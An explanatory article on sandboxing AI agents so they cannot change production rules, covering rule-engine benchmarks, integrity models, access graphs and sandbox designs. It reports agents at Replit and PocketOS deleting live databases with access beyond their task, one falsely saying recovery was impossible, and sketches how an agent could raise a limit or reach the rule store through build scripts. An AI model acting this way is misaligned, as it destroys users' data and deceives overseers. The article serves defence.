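# Sandboxing AI tools so they cannot alter deterministic production rules

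## What are deterministic production rules, and why keep AI tools from changing them?

Production rules are the rules that a live computer system applies to real cases, such as a bank's limit on each payment. Insurers use them to settle claims, hospitals to flag dangerous doses, and factories to stop overheating machines. (Older writing on artificial intelligence uses the same phrase for any if-then statement, whether or not it is in use.) Organisations usually make these rules deterministic, which means that the same input and stored data always give the same output.

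The rules are kept in a rule store, which may be a database, a file or a code repository. A program called a rule engine loads the rules, applies them to a case and returns a decision. The live system around the engine then carries out the decision, for example by paying a claim.

Many organisations now use AI tools, meaning software in which a language model reads, drafts or acts. An AI tool that chooses and carries out its own steps is an agent. AI tools can go through years of records and draft changes to the rules, and organisations want that help without letting the tools alter what the live system does. So they run the tools in a sandbox, an execution environment that limits which files, networks and systems a program can reach, and withhold write access to the rule store. Write access is the ability to change stored state, either directly or by making another component change it. For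 example, a program with no password to a database still has write access if it can get another program to delete records.

A good draft can still reach the live system by a separate route called promotion, which moves a proposed change from the sandbox into production. Each check the change must pass on the way, whether done by code or by a person, is called a gate.

### A rule that holds transfers

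Take a bank that holds any transfer above 10,000 to an account less than 30 days old, because thieves like to move stolen money through fresh accounts. The rule needs two facts about each transfer:

hold if amount > 10,000 and account age in days < 30

A transfer of 12,000 to a 12-day-old account meets both conditions, so the engine returns "hold" and a staff member reviews it. A transfer of exactly 10,000 goes through, and so does one of 50,000 to an account that is exactly 30 days old. If the customer sends the same 12,000 three weeks later, it also goes through. The engine is still deterministic, because the account's age has changed.

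The bank also runs an AI tool that studies past transfers and suggests rule changes. Suppose it finds a series of thefts of 9,500 each, just under the limit, and drafts a new limit of 9,000. The change would stop some thefts but delay some honest customers, so someone at the bank has to decide whether to make it. If the tool had write access to the rule store, it could change the limit without that decision, and the new limit would take effect the next time the engine loaded its rules.

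### Why the rules stay deterministic

Suppose a bank holds a customer's transfer in March and the customer complains in June. If the bank has kept the facts of the case, the account data from that time, and the version of the rules then in force, staff can rerun the case, get the same result, and identify the condition that produced it. An unrecorded edit to the rule store prevents this, even if the edit improved the rules.

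Testing depends on the same property. The bank can write a set of cases with the correct answers, including many near the thresholds (10,000 and 10,001, 29 days and 30), and run them all whenever somebody changes a rule. A case that passes today will pass tomorrow unless the rule or the data changes. If answers could vary from run to run, a pass would be only one sample of the system's behaviour, and much weaker evidence that the system works.

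### What happens when a language model applies the rules

An organisation could drop the rule engine, paste the rules into a prompt and ask a language model to decide each case. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) measured how well this works. All three authors are affiliated with Aethis, which develops its own rule engine, and they have published their scenarios and code.

Simpson and colleagues wrote 225 scenarios in four domains: two requirements for British naturalisation, an invented statute on certifying spacecraft crews, and an invented construction insurance policy that imitates real clauses from the London market. A model received the full text of the rules and the facts of one case as labelled values, and had to say whether the person or claim qualified. They normally ran each scenario three times and took the majority answer. They tested eight models from Anthropic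 and OpenAI, though not every model in every domain.

The errors clustered where exceptions have exceptions of their own. Under the spacecraft statute, a pilot needs 500 flight hours and a licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt, unless the mission is orbital, and anyone with 1,000 hours is exempt regardless. A candidate therefore satisfies the requirement if

A ∨ (B ∧ ¬C) ∨ D

is true, where A stands for having the hours and the licence, B for being 60 or over, C for an orbital mission and D for having 1,000 hours (∨ means "or", ∧ "and", ¬ "not"). A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence qualifies, because D is enough by itself. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the wrong answer on that candidate in every run.

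In March 2026, Opus 4.6 failed seven of the 68 spacecraft scenarios. Simpson and colleagues ran those seven another ten times each and got no correct answer in 70 attempts, so a majority vote would not have helped. A longer prompt, with an instruction to evaluate each exemption independently, cut wrongful rejections from seven to four but raised wrongful approvals from zero to 20, and accuracy fell from 90% to 65%.

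Then they repeated part of the test in April, with the same prompts and the same model names.

| | March 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, spacecraft | 61 of 68 | 67 of 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, spacecraft | 62 of 68 | 60 of 68 |
| GPT-5.4, construction insurance | 56 of 58 | 74 of 74 (enlarged set) |
| Compiled rules, spacecraft | 68 of 68 | 68 of 68 |

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had announced a new version. Most of the changes were improvements. On 20 harder insurance cases added later, GPT-5.4 at a low reasoning setting and the rule engine both got every case right, while the other three configurations scored 18 or 19. Simpson and colleagues also withdrew their earlier poor score for GPT-5.4 at the same setting after a rerun got 11 out of 11 correct.

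So accuracy alone is a weak argument for the rule engine, at least on these scenarios and against the best models of spring 2026. Drift is a stronger argument, because a bank that had tested one of these models in March would have been running something different in April without being told.

*Confidently Wrong* instead proposes using a language model to write the rules but not to apply them. The model drafts rules from the legislation in a restricted language. A compiler turns the draft into logical formulas like the one above, and a program called a solver checks whether they hold for the facts of each case. Each evaluation takes less than a millisecond, while GPT-5.4 takes two to five seconds and costs about two cents. If a provider changes its model, the rules that the organisation has already compiled stay the same. However, the compiler and the solver become part of the trusted base,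 the components that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold.

The engine's perfect scores (225 out of 225) mostly confirm that it executes its rules as written, because the benchmark takes its correct answers from those same formal rules. If a rule misstates the law, the engine gives a wrong answer every time it applies that rule. Simpson and colleagues explicitly guarantee only correct execution, not that the formal rules match the law or that the system found all the relevant law.

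A more independent comparison used LegalBench, a public collection of legal reasoning tasks. A language model extracted the facts from each text and the engine applied the rules to them, and together they got 900 of 949 cases right. Over all nine tasks, this combination did significantly better than each of three models working alone. On the six tasks the researchers drew at random, though, its lead over the two Anthropic models was too small to be statistically significant. Its large lead over GPT-5.4 came mostly from the format of the prompt. On one task, removing the worked examples from the prompt raised GPT-5.4's score from 54% to 93%, which is another reason to be nervous about letting a model decide cases.

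All of these models could probably handle a rule as short as the transfer hold. But real rules gain exceptions over the years, and the bank would still be accountable for a decision procedure that its supplier can change overnight.

### Drafting rules, acting under them, maintaining the system

Language models that are kept out of rule evaluation can still do related work. At the bank, an AI tool might draft a rule, such as the proposed limit of 9,000. An agent might instead act under the rules, handling customers' complaints and requesting the release of a held transfer. An agent might also maintain the system that runs the rules, for example by updating the payment software or moving the database to a new server. A bad draft has no effect until someone adopts it, but a bad maintenance command can take effect at once. Yadav (2026) warns in *AI-assisted code creates new kinds of risk for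 payment infrastructure* that people can now rewrite the code under payment systems faster than they can check its reliability.

Worked-out designs exist for the first two uses. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) catalogues thirteen ways to couple a language model with executable rules. The one that fits an agent that takes actions is "Model Proposes, Rules Dispose". The model proposes a single action, which enters the rule engine as data. A rule admits the action or refuses it with a reason, and a separate host program carries out only admitted actions. After a refusal, the model receives the reason and proposes again, up to a fixed number of steps.

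Their sample program has a model tell an applicant which documents a master's programme requires. The task allows two actions, looking up the requirements and answering the applicant. If the model proposes a third, such as sending an offer of admission, the rules reject it as "action not granted for this task". The model also cannot close the task just by declaring it finished, because a rule first checks for a record of the look-up. At the bank, the agent would propose releasing a held transfer, and a rule would allow this only if, for instance, a member of staff had confirmed the recipient.

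For drafting rules, the catalogue lists "Model as Author", in which the model writes a rule, a checker runs it in a copy of the system against test cases the model has not seen, and a person decides whether to adopt it. Handschuh and colleagues tried this on the sentence "A claim above 500 francs needs a receipt." All five runs produced a rule that passed the six hidden cases, though two of the runs needed one repair each. The trial was small and the rule very simple, and they point out that a draft can pass every case and still be wrong in situations the cases don't cover.

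There is even less evidence for "Model Proposes, Rules Dispose". Handschuh and colleagues report one demonstration run and say that no measurement isolates the pattern yet. They also do not find that adding rules is always worthwhile. In a simple review of five documents, a model alone was right in all 12 runs and cost less than half as much as the model and rules together. The argument for the pattern is that the rules limit what can happen, whatever the model proposes.

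That bound applies only while the model cannot edit the rules. Suppose the bank's agent is not allowed to release a held transfer but can write to the rule store. It could remove the hold by raising the limit from 10,000 to a million. An agent could do this without malice if the hold blocked its task and it treated the hold as a fault to fix.

### Two agents that had write access

Agents doing development and maintenance work have already destroyed live data in much this way. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app on Replit, a platform where users describe the software they want and an AI agent builds it. The agent deleted the app's live database. Fortune (2025) reported the loss of records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, during a freeze that was supposed to stop all changes to production.

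Only instructions to the agent enforced the freeze. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* mentions eleven warnings in capital letters and explains that the agent could delete the data because development and production shared a single database, which gave it direct access to the production database during development. The agent's output also falsely described recovery as impossible, but Lemkin got the data back by hand.

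Replit responded by removing the permission. In a July 20 post that NDTV reproduced, its chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the company had begun to separate the two databases automatically "to prevent this categorically". According to Replit's *Development and production databases*, the agent now reads live data through a read-only copy and cannot change the original. It can still add or delete tables in the development database, and those structural changes reach production when the user approves them and publishes the app.

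PocketOS, Jer Crane's company, makes booking software for car rental firms. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted its production database. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate test environment, when it ran into a mismatch of credentials (passwords, keys or tokens that let their holder act on a system). It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the firm that hosted the data, using a Railway token it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to manage web domains, but it also allowed deletions. A single request deleted the live volume, along with the backups stored in it, in nine seconds. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reported an outage of more than 30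 hours.

Crane blamed Railway for issuing tokens that nobody could restrict. Giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, but that this one had access to the whole account and the process of creating it did not make the choice obvious. In both versions, the fault lay in an account-wide token that the agent could reach. Railway's API also deleted volumes immediately, while its dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion. Railway has since added the same delay to the API. It also recovered the data, but only after Crane had fallen back on a three-month-old backup.

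PocketOS also had written rules against destructive commands. Crane concluded that "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing," and the Replit case supports that. PocketOS did have the separate environment that SaaStr lacked, but the separation didn't protect it. The agent never logged in to the production database. It could read a file on the developer's machine and send a request over the internet, which Railway's software carried out. Separating the environments would have been enough only if the agent had also lacked either a usable credential or egress (network traffic leaving the sandbox) to Railway.

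Neither account mentions an attacker. An outsider could have tried to cause the same result through prompt injection, which means placing text in a model's input that makes it follow someone else's instructions, and would have had the same permissions. Both companies lost customer data, and neither account involves production rules. But rules are also stored in a database or a set of files, and the bank's limit of 10,000 might be a single row.

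## What exactly is promised when a tool has no write access?

The promise is that, whatever the tool does, the rule store changes only through approved changes. To put it exactly, let R(t) be the contents of the rule store at step t, and treat a change c as a function that turns one set of rules into another. Then, at every step and for every possible sequence of actions by the tool,

if R(t+1) ≠ R(t), then R(t+1) = c(R(t)) for some approved change c

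So if the bank's limit drops from 10,000 to 9,000, somebody approved exactly that edit. "Every possible sequence" includes careless commands and commands an attacker supplies through prompt injection, so the bank can check the promise without predicting how the model will behave. Because deleting a rule counts as a change, the promise also covers the kind of loss SaaStr and PocketOS suffered.

Between the 1970s and the early 1990s, researchers worked out the parts of this promise, often for the US military, but they did not agree on one definition. Ivan (1991) compared three models and found no accepted standard for data integrity, although one existed for data security.

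### Checking every access

The US Air Force asked a panel how people with different security clearances could share one computer. In its report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), the panel assumed a malicious user who has a legitimate account and can write and run any program. An AI agent that can run its own code is in much the same position, whether or not anyone intends harm.

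The panel's answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a subject (a user or program) to use an object (such as a file, program or device). If A(s, o) is the set of operations that subject s may perform on object o, the monitor enforces

s performs p on o only if p ∈ A(s, o)

Suppose the bank keeps its rules in a code repository with two branches, which are separate lines of changes. The tool writes to a draft branch. An approver who accepts a draft copies it to the main branch, and a build server, a machine that tests and installs software, copies the main branch to the rule store. The permissions form a table called an access matrix:

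| | Draft branch | Main branch | Rule store |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tool | read, write | read | none |
| Approver | read | read, write | none |
| Build server | read, run scripts | read, run scripts | write |
| Rule engine | none | none | read |

The tool has no permission on the rule store, and many people would stop checking there.

Anderson required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough to analyse and test completely. A Honeywell system of the time did not meet these requirements. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own memory, but stopped checking while the operating system did work for that program. The operating system therefore had to count as part of the security mechanism, and at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was too big to analyse.

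The report is also sceptical of "tiger teams", groups hired to break into a system, because their attacks can reveal flaws but can't show that the system is secure. Likewise, if a bank's agent fails to escape during a week of tests, the bank has learned little about the commands the agent didn't try.

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, apply the same ideas to agents. They treat the language model as an untrusted user and the agent runtime, the program that carries out the model's requests, as the operating system's kernel. All four agents they tested enforced file permissions at the same privilege level as the code that processes input. An attacker who takes over that code could therefore also take over the permission check, which the tampering requirement is meant to prevent.

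### Low-integrity subjects may not write upwards

An access matrix records what the bank has allowed, but not why. Kenneth Biba supplied a general rule in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), also written for the Air Force. He compared direct attacks to an assault with a knife and indirect ones to poison in food. Overwriting the transfer limit would be a direct attack, while supplying a bad script that a trusted program later runs would be an indirect one.

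Biba gives every subject and object an integrity level, written il. An object's level depends on how much damage its corruption could do. A subject's level depends on how trustworthy its user is, and should be no higher than its task requires. His strict integrity policy has three rules:

- s may modify o only if il(o) ≤ il(s)
- s may observe o only if il(s) ≤ il(o)
- s₁ may invoke s₂ only if il(s₂) ≤ il(s₁)

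A subject may write only to its own level or below, read only from its own level or above, and start only programs at its own level or below. Running a file counts as reading it, because the program takes its instructions from the file.

These rules also stop indirect attacks. Suppose subject s₁ reads object o₁ and writes to o₂. Then il(o₂) ≤ il(s₁) by the first rule and il(s₁) ≤ il(o₁) by the second, so il(o₂) ≤ il(o₁). The same reasoning applies to a chain of any length. If the tool's drafts have a low level and the rule store a high one, nothing in a draft can reach the store through any series of programs. This guarantee depends on the levels being assigned correctly.

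The bank wants good drafts to reach the store, but under strict integrity, an approver trusted to change the rules could not read a draft. The MITRE report describes two alternatives. Under the "low-water mark" policy, the approver could read the draft but would then drop to its integrity level and lose the ability to change the rules. Under the "ring" policy, subjects may read anything and are responsible for checking what they read, but they still may not write to or invoke anything at a higher integrity level. The bank's arrangement is closest to the ring policy, although people who speak of the "Biba model" usually mean strict integrity, according to Young's *Modeling Integrity*.

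Levels can't remove the need for trust. Purdue University's *Integrity* points out that a program can leak a secret only if it has read it, but can introduce bad data without having read any. For example, a bug in the build server could corrupt the limit without involving the tool.

### Noninterference, and why it fails here

Biba's rules restrict operations. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, instead define security by its effect. They model a system as a machine that receives commands from users and shows each user some output. Let w be a history of commands, out(w, u) what user u sees after it, and purge(w, G) the same history with every command from group G deleted. Group G does not interfere with group G′ if

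out(w, u) = out(purge(w, G), u) for every history w and every user u in G′

In other words, one group's commands do not affect what the other group sees. For the bank, G is the AI tool, u is the rule engine, and what u sees is the rules it loads. If the condition held, the engine would load the same rules whether the tool had run all year or had never been switched on.

A single good proposal breaks the condition, even when everyone does what the bank wants. For example, the tool drafts a limit of 9,000, the approver approves the current draft, and the engine loads 9,000. If the tool's command is removed from this history, the approver approves the unchanged draft and the engine loads 10,000 instead.

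The bank could formally satisfy the equation by having the approver type the new limit. The whole change would then be in the approver's command, so deleting the tool's commands would leave it intact. But the approver would still have got the idea from the tool. Goguen and Meseguer explicitly leave out information that users get from outside the system.

Rushby's *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (1992) examines this pattern, in which A may influence B and B may influence C, but A may not influence C directly. Strict noninterference forbids A any effect on C, even through B. Permitting A to influence C would be too weak, because A could then write to C without going through B. Rushby adopts a repair by Haigh and Young that deletes fewer commands.

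The repaired purge works backwards from the end of the history. It starts with a list containing only the engine. A command stays if the party that gave it is allowed to influence somebody on the list, and that party then joins the list. Otherwise the command goes. The tool may influence the approver, and the approver may influence the engine, so a history might come out like this:

| Command | Result |
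|---|---|
| 1. Tool drafts a limit of 9,000 | stays, because the approver acts later |
| 2. Approver approves the draft | stays |
| 3. Tool changes the draft to 1,000,000 | goes, because no approver acts later |

Security now means that the engine loads the same rules after the full history as after the purged one. In this example, it must load 9,000. A system that installs whatever the draft branch contains at loading time would load a million and fail the test.

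The new condition is still weaker than the bank needs. Suppose the tool drafts a limit of a million, and the approver then approves a spelling correction in another rule. The tool's command stays in the purged history because an approver acted after it, so a system that installed the limit along with the spelling correction would satisfy the condition. Rushby treats what the component in the middle must do as a separate problem. The tool can influence the rules only through the approval step, so the guarantee depends on that step installing what the approver accepted and nothing else.

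### What the approval step has to do

David Clark and David Wilson dealt with that step in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). They argued that businesses care more about preventing fraud and error than about secrecy, and took their model from accounting. In response, the US National Bureau of Standards held a workshop that October, which Katzke and Ruthberg documented in *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (1989).

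Clark and Wilson allow users to change protected data only through well-formed transactions, which are programs that someone has certified to keep valid data valid. If V is the set of valid states, d the current data and T such a program, then

if d ∈ V, then T(d) ∈ V

Double-entry bookkeeping is the classic example, since each entry has a matching one and the books still balance. The system stores a list of which user may run which transaction on which data, so permission to change a record is always tied to a particular program.

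The model also covers input that nobody has vetted, which describes an AI tool's draft well. For every possible input x, the transaction has to produce a valid result or leave the data alone:

if d ∈ V, then T(d, x) ∈ V or T(d, x) = d

Suppose the bank defines a rule set as valid if its limit is between 5,000 and 20,000. The program that installs approved changes then rejects a limit of a million, even if a tired approver has accepted it. It allows 9,000, but it would also allow 19,000, which might be a very bad choice.

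The other half of the model is separation of duty, which divides a sensitive operation among different people. In purchasing, the person who orders goods should not also confirm their arrival and authorise payment. For a rule change c, the bank needs at least

proposer(c) ≠ approver(c)

This inequality depends on the login system, because a tool that can use two accounts could propose a change with one and approve it with the other. Clark and Wilson therefore require the system to authenticate each user who runs a transaction and to log enough information for someone to reconstruct what happened. They also forbid anyone who certifies a transaction from running it. In practice, well-formed transactions and separation of duty define "approved" in the original promise.

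### A path that no permission list shows

The bank's access matrix has a serious flaw. The build server runs the test scripts in the draft branch whenever the tool saves a draft. The same server installs approved rules, so it holds the deployment credential, which allows writing to the rule store. The tool could add a line to a test script that uses this credential to set the limit to a million. The server would run the script, and the rule store would accept the change as coming from the server.

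Each operation is permitted. The tool writes to its own branch, and the server runs a script as usual and writes to the rule store. Together, these operations give the tool indirect write access to the rule store.

The bank can find such paths with an access graph, in which an arrow from X to Y means that X can change what Y contains or does. Its arrows are:

- tool → draft branch
- draft branch → build server
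- draft branch → approver
- approver → main branch
- main branch → build server
- build server → rule store
- rule store → rule engine

A search can show whether the tool can reach the rule store without going through the approver. It leaves out the approver, starts at the tool, and at each step adds everything that an arrow leads to from something already found. A second search also leaves out the arrow from the draft branch to the build server.

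| Step | Original graph | One arrow removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | tool | tool |
| 1 | adds draft branch | adds draft branch |
| 2 | adds build server | adds nothing |
| 3 | adds rule store | |
| 4 | adds rule engine | |

Without an arrow from the tool to the rule store, the tool can reach only its own branch. If the graph also includes the approver, the tool can reach the rule store, but only through the approver.

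The bank probably still wants to test drafts, and can do so on a second server that has no deployment credential. But if both servers share a folder of saved files, the test server can write something there that the build server later runs, which reopens the path to production. Approved scripts can also reopen it. If the main branch contains test scripts as well as rules, the approver has to read both, because the build server will run those scripts while it has the credential.

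Strict integrity would have caught the original flaw. A server that may write to the rule store has a high level, so it may not run a low-level script. Rushby also proves a theorem that turns the search into a check on pairs. It requires a working reference monitor and the following condition for every storage location n:

if u can alter n and v can observe n, then the policy must allow u to influence v

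The tool can alter the draft branch, and the build server can observe that branch. The bank never meant the tool to influence the build server, so the check fails.

Rushby's theorem assumes that permissions stay fixed. In real systems somebody can change them, so the graph should also include the right to change permissions. On Multics, the operating system that the MITRE report discusses, anyone who could modify a directory could give themselves access to everything beneath it. A footnote in the report suggests a utility that would list all users who could gain access to an object, which would be much more useful to the bank than a list of who has access now. Credentials in readable files also add arrows to the graph, as at PocketOS, where one forgotten token connected the agent to the production volume.

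Reachability analysis can raise false alarms. Goguen and Meseguer complain that chaining together all potential flows produces many cases that cannot occur. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro also criticise analyses that consider only the arrangement of the access graph. For example, the build server might run draft scripts under a separate account that cannot read the credential, and a graph with a single node for the server would not show this. A false alarm wastes some staff time, but a missing arrow is far worse because the bank will believe in a separation that doesn't exist.

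### What the promise leaves out

The system can still produce wrong outputs when the rule store is safe. The engine may have a bug, or may receive a wrong account-opening date and release a transfer that it should have held. The tool's reports may also be false, as they were at SaaStr, and a tool can do some kinds of harm without changing any rules.

Secrecy is a separate goal from integrity, and the two can conflict. The MITRE report gives the example of a database of transport routes that everyone should be able to read but almost nobody should be able to change. Biba's rules let a low-integrity tool read high-integrity data. The bank's tool can therefore read the 10,000 limit without breaking the promise, and if it can also send data out, it might pass the limit on to thieves.

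The promise also doesn't cover availability. It rules out unapproved changes but doesn't guarantee that approved ones take effect. The tool could flood the build server with test jobs and delay an urgent fix by a day without breaking the promise.

Finally, approved rules can be bad. Biba defined integrity as keeping to a standard of behaviour and deliberately made no claim about the quality of that standard. The promise still holds if the approver accepts a limit of 9,000 that turns out to delay thousands of honest customers.

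### What has to work for the promise to hold

The bank's trusted base is larger than the word "sandbox" suggests. It includes:

- the permission system that guards the rule store, and everyone who can change those permissions
- the operating-system kernel or virtual machine that confines the tool
- the build server and the program that installs approved changes, with the scripts, compilers and libraries they use
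- the login system and the places that store credentials
- the approvers, and the software that shows them each change
- the hardware, the network connections and the physical security of the machines

Anderson leaves several of these outside the reference monitor, including user authentication, physical security and communications, and assumes that other measures protect them. The rule engine is on the list only if it can write to the rule store. A faulty engine with read-only access would make wrong decisions but could not change the rules. Few banks could analyse everything on the list completely, so most fall short of Anderson's third requirement.

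The language model is not part of the trusted base, which is the main advantage of this arrangement. The promise is no weaker if the supplier replaces the model overnight, as may have happened between March and April in the tests by Simpson and colleagues. However, the model becomes part of the trusted base if the bank lets it approve changes, or lets an agent maintain the installation program without independent review. Anderson's panel had a similar worry about computer manufacturers, whose maintenance staff could leave a hidden "trap door" in an operating system. It recommended keeping the security functions in one or a few modules, written by fully cleared people in a secure environment.

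## How does a sandbox stop a program from writing outside it?

To change a file or contact another machine, a program has to send a request to an operating-system kernel or some other component that it doesn't control, and that component can deny the request. Sandboxes differ in where they block requests, how much of the host (the machine that runs the sandbox) the program can still reach, and how long they take to start.

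### One refused write

Suppose the bank's agent works on a machine with a copy of the rules in the file /rules/limits.txt. The sandbox lets the agent read the file but not change it. The agent tries to raise the transfer limit to a million:

1. The language model outputs a tool call, a piece of text that names a tool (here, "run a shell command") and gives the command.
2. The agent runtime reads this text and starts a shell inside the sandbox.
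3. The shell has no direct access to the disk, so it makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel, to open the file for writing.
4. The kernel looks up the path, finds that the directory is read-only for this process, and returns an error code instead of an open file.
5. The shell prints "Read-only file system", and the runtime passes the message back to the model.

The model may then try to change the file's permissions or write through a different program. Each attempt triggers another system call and another check. The result is the same whatever the prompt says and whatever the model's reason for trying, provided the kernel has no exploitable bugs and nobody has left a second, writable path to the same file.

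However, the bank's live rules are in a database on another server. The agent would reach that database over the network, and the file check in step 4 doesn't apply to network connections.

### Sandboxes that share the host's kernel

Linux can use namespaces to give a process its own version of parts of the system. A mount namespace holds a separate list of directories, so /rules can be read-only and the user's home directory can be missing. A network namespace can leave the process with no outside connection. Bubblewrap is a small program that sets up namespaces and starts a command inside them.

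Two other Linux features restrict what the process may request. Seccomp filters system calls, and Landlock lets a process without administrator rights limit its own access to files and network ports. On macOS, the kernel enforces similar limits on file and network access through Apple's Seatbelt.

In all these cases the host's kernel enforces the boundary, and the confined program shares that kernel with everything else on the machine. shayon.dev's *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (2026) counts roughly 340 Linux system calls, of which Docker's default filter blocks 40 to 50. A bug in any of the remaining calls could let a program take over the host, regardless of its namespaces.

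*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux sandbox in which the kernel enforces fixed rules, such as "write only in this directory". A supervisor process outside the sandbox decides whether to allow operations that depend on values known only at run time, such as the address of a connection. But a program can have several threads sharing memory, so one thread could request a permitted address and another could replace it after the check but before the kernel uses it. The supervisor therefore copies the address once, checks the copy and opens the connection itself. In ten small tests, the sandbox allowed and refused exactly what its policy required. Wang and Zheng do not claim protection against kernel bugs.

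A container combines namespaces and seccomp with limits on memory and processor time. It also packages a program with the libraries it needs, so it is easy to move between machines. But it still uses the host's kernel, and attackers have repeatedly escaped from containers through flaws in the kernel or the container software.

### Putting another kernel in between

Google's gVisor places a second kernel, the Sentry, between the program and the host. The Sentry is an ordinary process that reimplements about 200 Linux system calls in the programming language Go. When the bank's agent tries to open limits.txt for writing, the request goes to the Sentry. A separate process, the Gofer, handles permitted file operations.

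The Sentry uses only about 70 kinds of host system call. According to shayon.dev, an attacker would first have to take over the Sentry and then escape through those 70. gVisor still relies on the host's kernel and files. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) points out that gVisor does not necessarily make private copies of files stored on the host. The paper is about information leaking through such sharing, which threatens secrecy more than the integrity of the rules.

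A microVM is a virtual machine with most of the usual hardware emulation removed. It runs its own complete kernel, the guest kernel, which handles the program's system calls. A hypervisor uses processor features to keep the guest's memory separate from the host's. Another program on the host, the virtual machine monitor, supplies a few simple devices, such as a virtual disk. Firecracker, which Amazon uses for its Lambda service, is one such monitor.

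An attacker can reach the host only through a flaw in the hypervisor, the monitor or the processor. That leaves much less code to attack, but the usual Linux hypervisor, KVM, is part of the host's kernel, so the trusted base still includes that kernel. An agent that gains full control of the guest can undo anything the guest kernel enforces. If only the guest kernel makes /rules read-only, the agent can make it writable again, so the host has to enforce that restriction.

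WebAssembly is a format for compiled programs. A program in this format cannot make system calls and can only call functions that its host program supplies. If the host supplies no function for writing files, the program cannot write them. The WebAssembly runtime enforces this boundary and checks that the program stays within its own memory. The program and its host share the runtime and whatever the supplied functions can do.

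WebAssembly would be awkward for an agent that runs arbitrary shell commands, because every program the agent uses would have to be compiled to WebAssembly. It is better suited to testing a draft rule, which the bank could compile as a function that takes the facts of a transfer and returns "hold" or "release", with no access to files or the network.

### What the isolation costs

Start-up times vary greatly, partly because researchers time different things. The Sandlock figure below comes from Wang and Zheng. In *Goldilocks Isolation*, Moore and Zenla (2025) timed full container starts on one server, with the container images already on disk. They work for Edera, which sells a competing virtual machine system. The remaining figures come from *WebAssembly and Unikernels* by Fiasco, Besozzi and colleagues (2025).

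| Sandbox | Boundary | Start-up | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | host kernel | 6 ms | running one trivial command |
| Docker container | host kernel | 572 ms | full container start |
| gVisor | user-space kernel | 684 ms | full container start |
| Kata Containers (microVM) | hypervisor | 1,913 ms | full container start |
| Firecracker (microVM) | hypervisor | 2,422 ms | full container start |
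| Firecracker (microVM) | hypervisor | 94 to 96 ms | start of a minimal one-program system |
| Wasmtime (WebAssembly) | runtime | 5.6 to 188 ms | loading and compiling a function |

The two Firecracker results differ by a factor of 25. Fiasco and colleagues started a unikernel, a single program linked with only the operating-system parts it needs, while Moore and Zenla counted everything up to a working Linux container. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) reports that a Firecracker microVM boots in about 125 ms and has 3 MB of memory overhead. Those numbers are accurate for what they measure but a poor guide to how long an agent waits for a usable environment.

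Most of the wait for a sandbox to start may be unrelated to its boundary. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) started a container with three large Python packages on a machine that had none of the files. This took 17.4 seconds, including 15 seconds to download and unpack a single layer of the image. Restoring a snapshot, which is a saved copy of a running sandbox, took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds with one of the packages already loaded. Operators can also keep a pool of started sandboxes ready. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) recommends such pools because each session should get a new sandbox, so that nothing from one user's session carries over to another's.

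How much a sandbox slows a program depends on what the program does. In a web-server test by Moore and Zenla, gVisor took 220 ms and Docker took 15 ms. In a healthcare deployment, *Caging the Agents* (2026) found that gVisor added 2 to 5 ms to each new connection and 20 to 40% to the time for sequential file reads. The delay hardly mattered there because the agents waited 500 to 3,000 ms for each model response.

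WebAssembly's performance results are mixed. Fiasco and colleagues ran an image-processing function in 149 ms under WebAssembly and 101 ms under Firecracker. But in a telecommunications program, *Enabling Real-Time Programmability for RAN Functions* (2026) measured 29% extra processing for WebAssembly and 65% for a container.

Capacity matters more to very large operators. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, runs about three million sandboxes a day on one unit of its platform. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one server holds up to 3,200 containers but only 800 microVMs.

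A bank that runs a few agents for an hour at a time can ignore nearly all of this. Two extra seconds at the start of an hour-long analysis don't justify choosing a weaker boundary. A light sandbox makes more sense on a programmer's laptop, where an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute, but even there one microVM can stay running between commands.

### Which files the sandbox can reach

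A sandbox with no files is safe but not much use for studying rules. Mounting a directory makes its files available inside the sandbox, and the choice of mount can matter as much as the choice of kernel. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes the mount options in Docker Sandboxes, a product that runs each agent in its own microVM.

A sandbox can run without mounting any outside directories, so the agent works only on the sandbox's own disk. The bank would copy in whatever files the agent needs, and deleting the sandbox deletes everything on that disk.

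Docker mounts the user's code repository read-only, and the agent works on a private clone inside the microVM. Even with full control of the microVM, the agent cannot change the original. A user on the host later fetches the agent's changes and chooses which to keep. If the agent only needs to read the code, a read-only mount works without the clone.

**Direct mount.** The agent and the user share the same files, and each edit appears on the host at once.

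A direct mount can let an agent affect the host without escaping the sandbox. Projects often contain files that run automatically, such as Git hooks (scripts that run when someone saves or uploads a change), build scripts and editor settings. If the agent edits one, the user may later run it on the host with their own credentials. This is the same flaw as the test script on the bank's build server. Edits to Git hooks are easy to miss because they do not appear in Git's usual list of changes.

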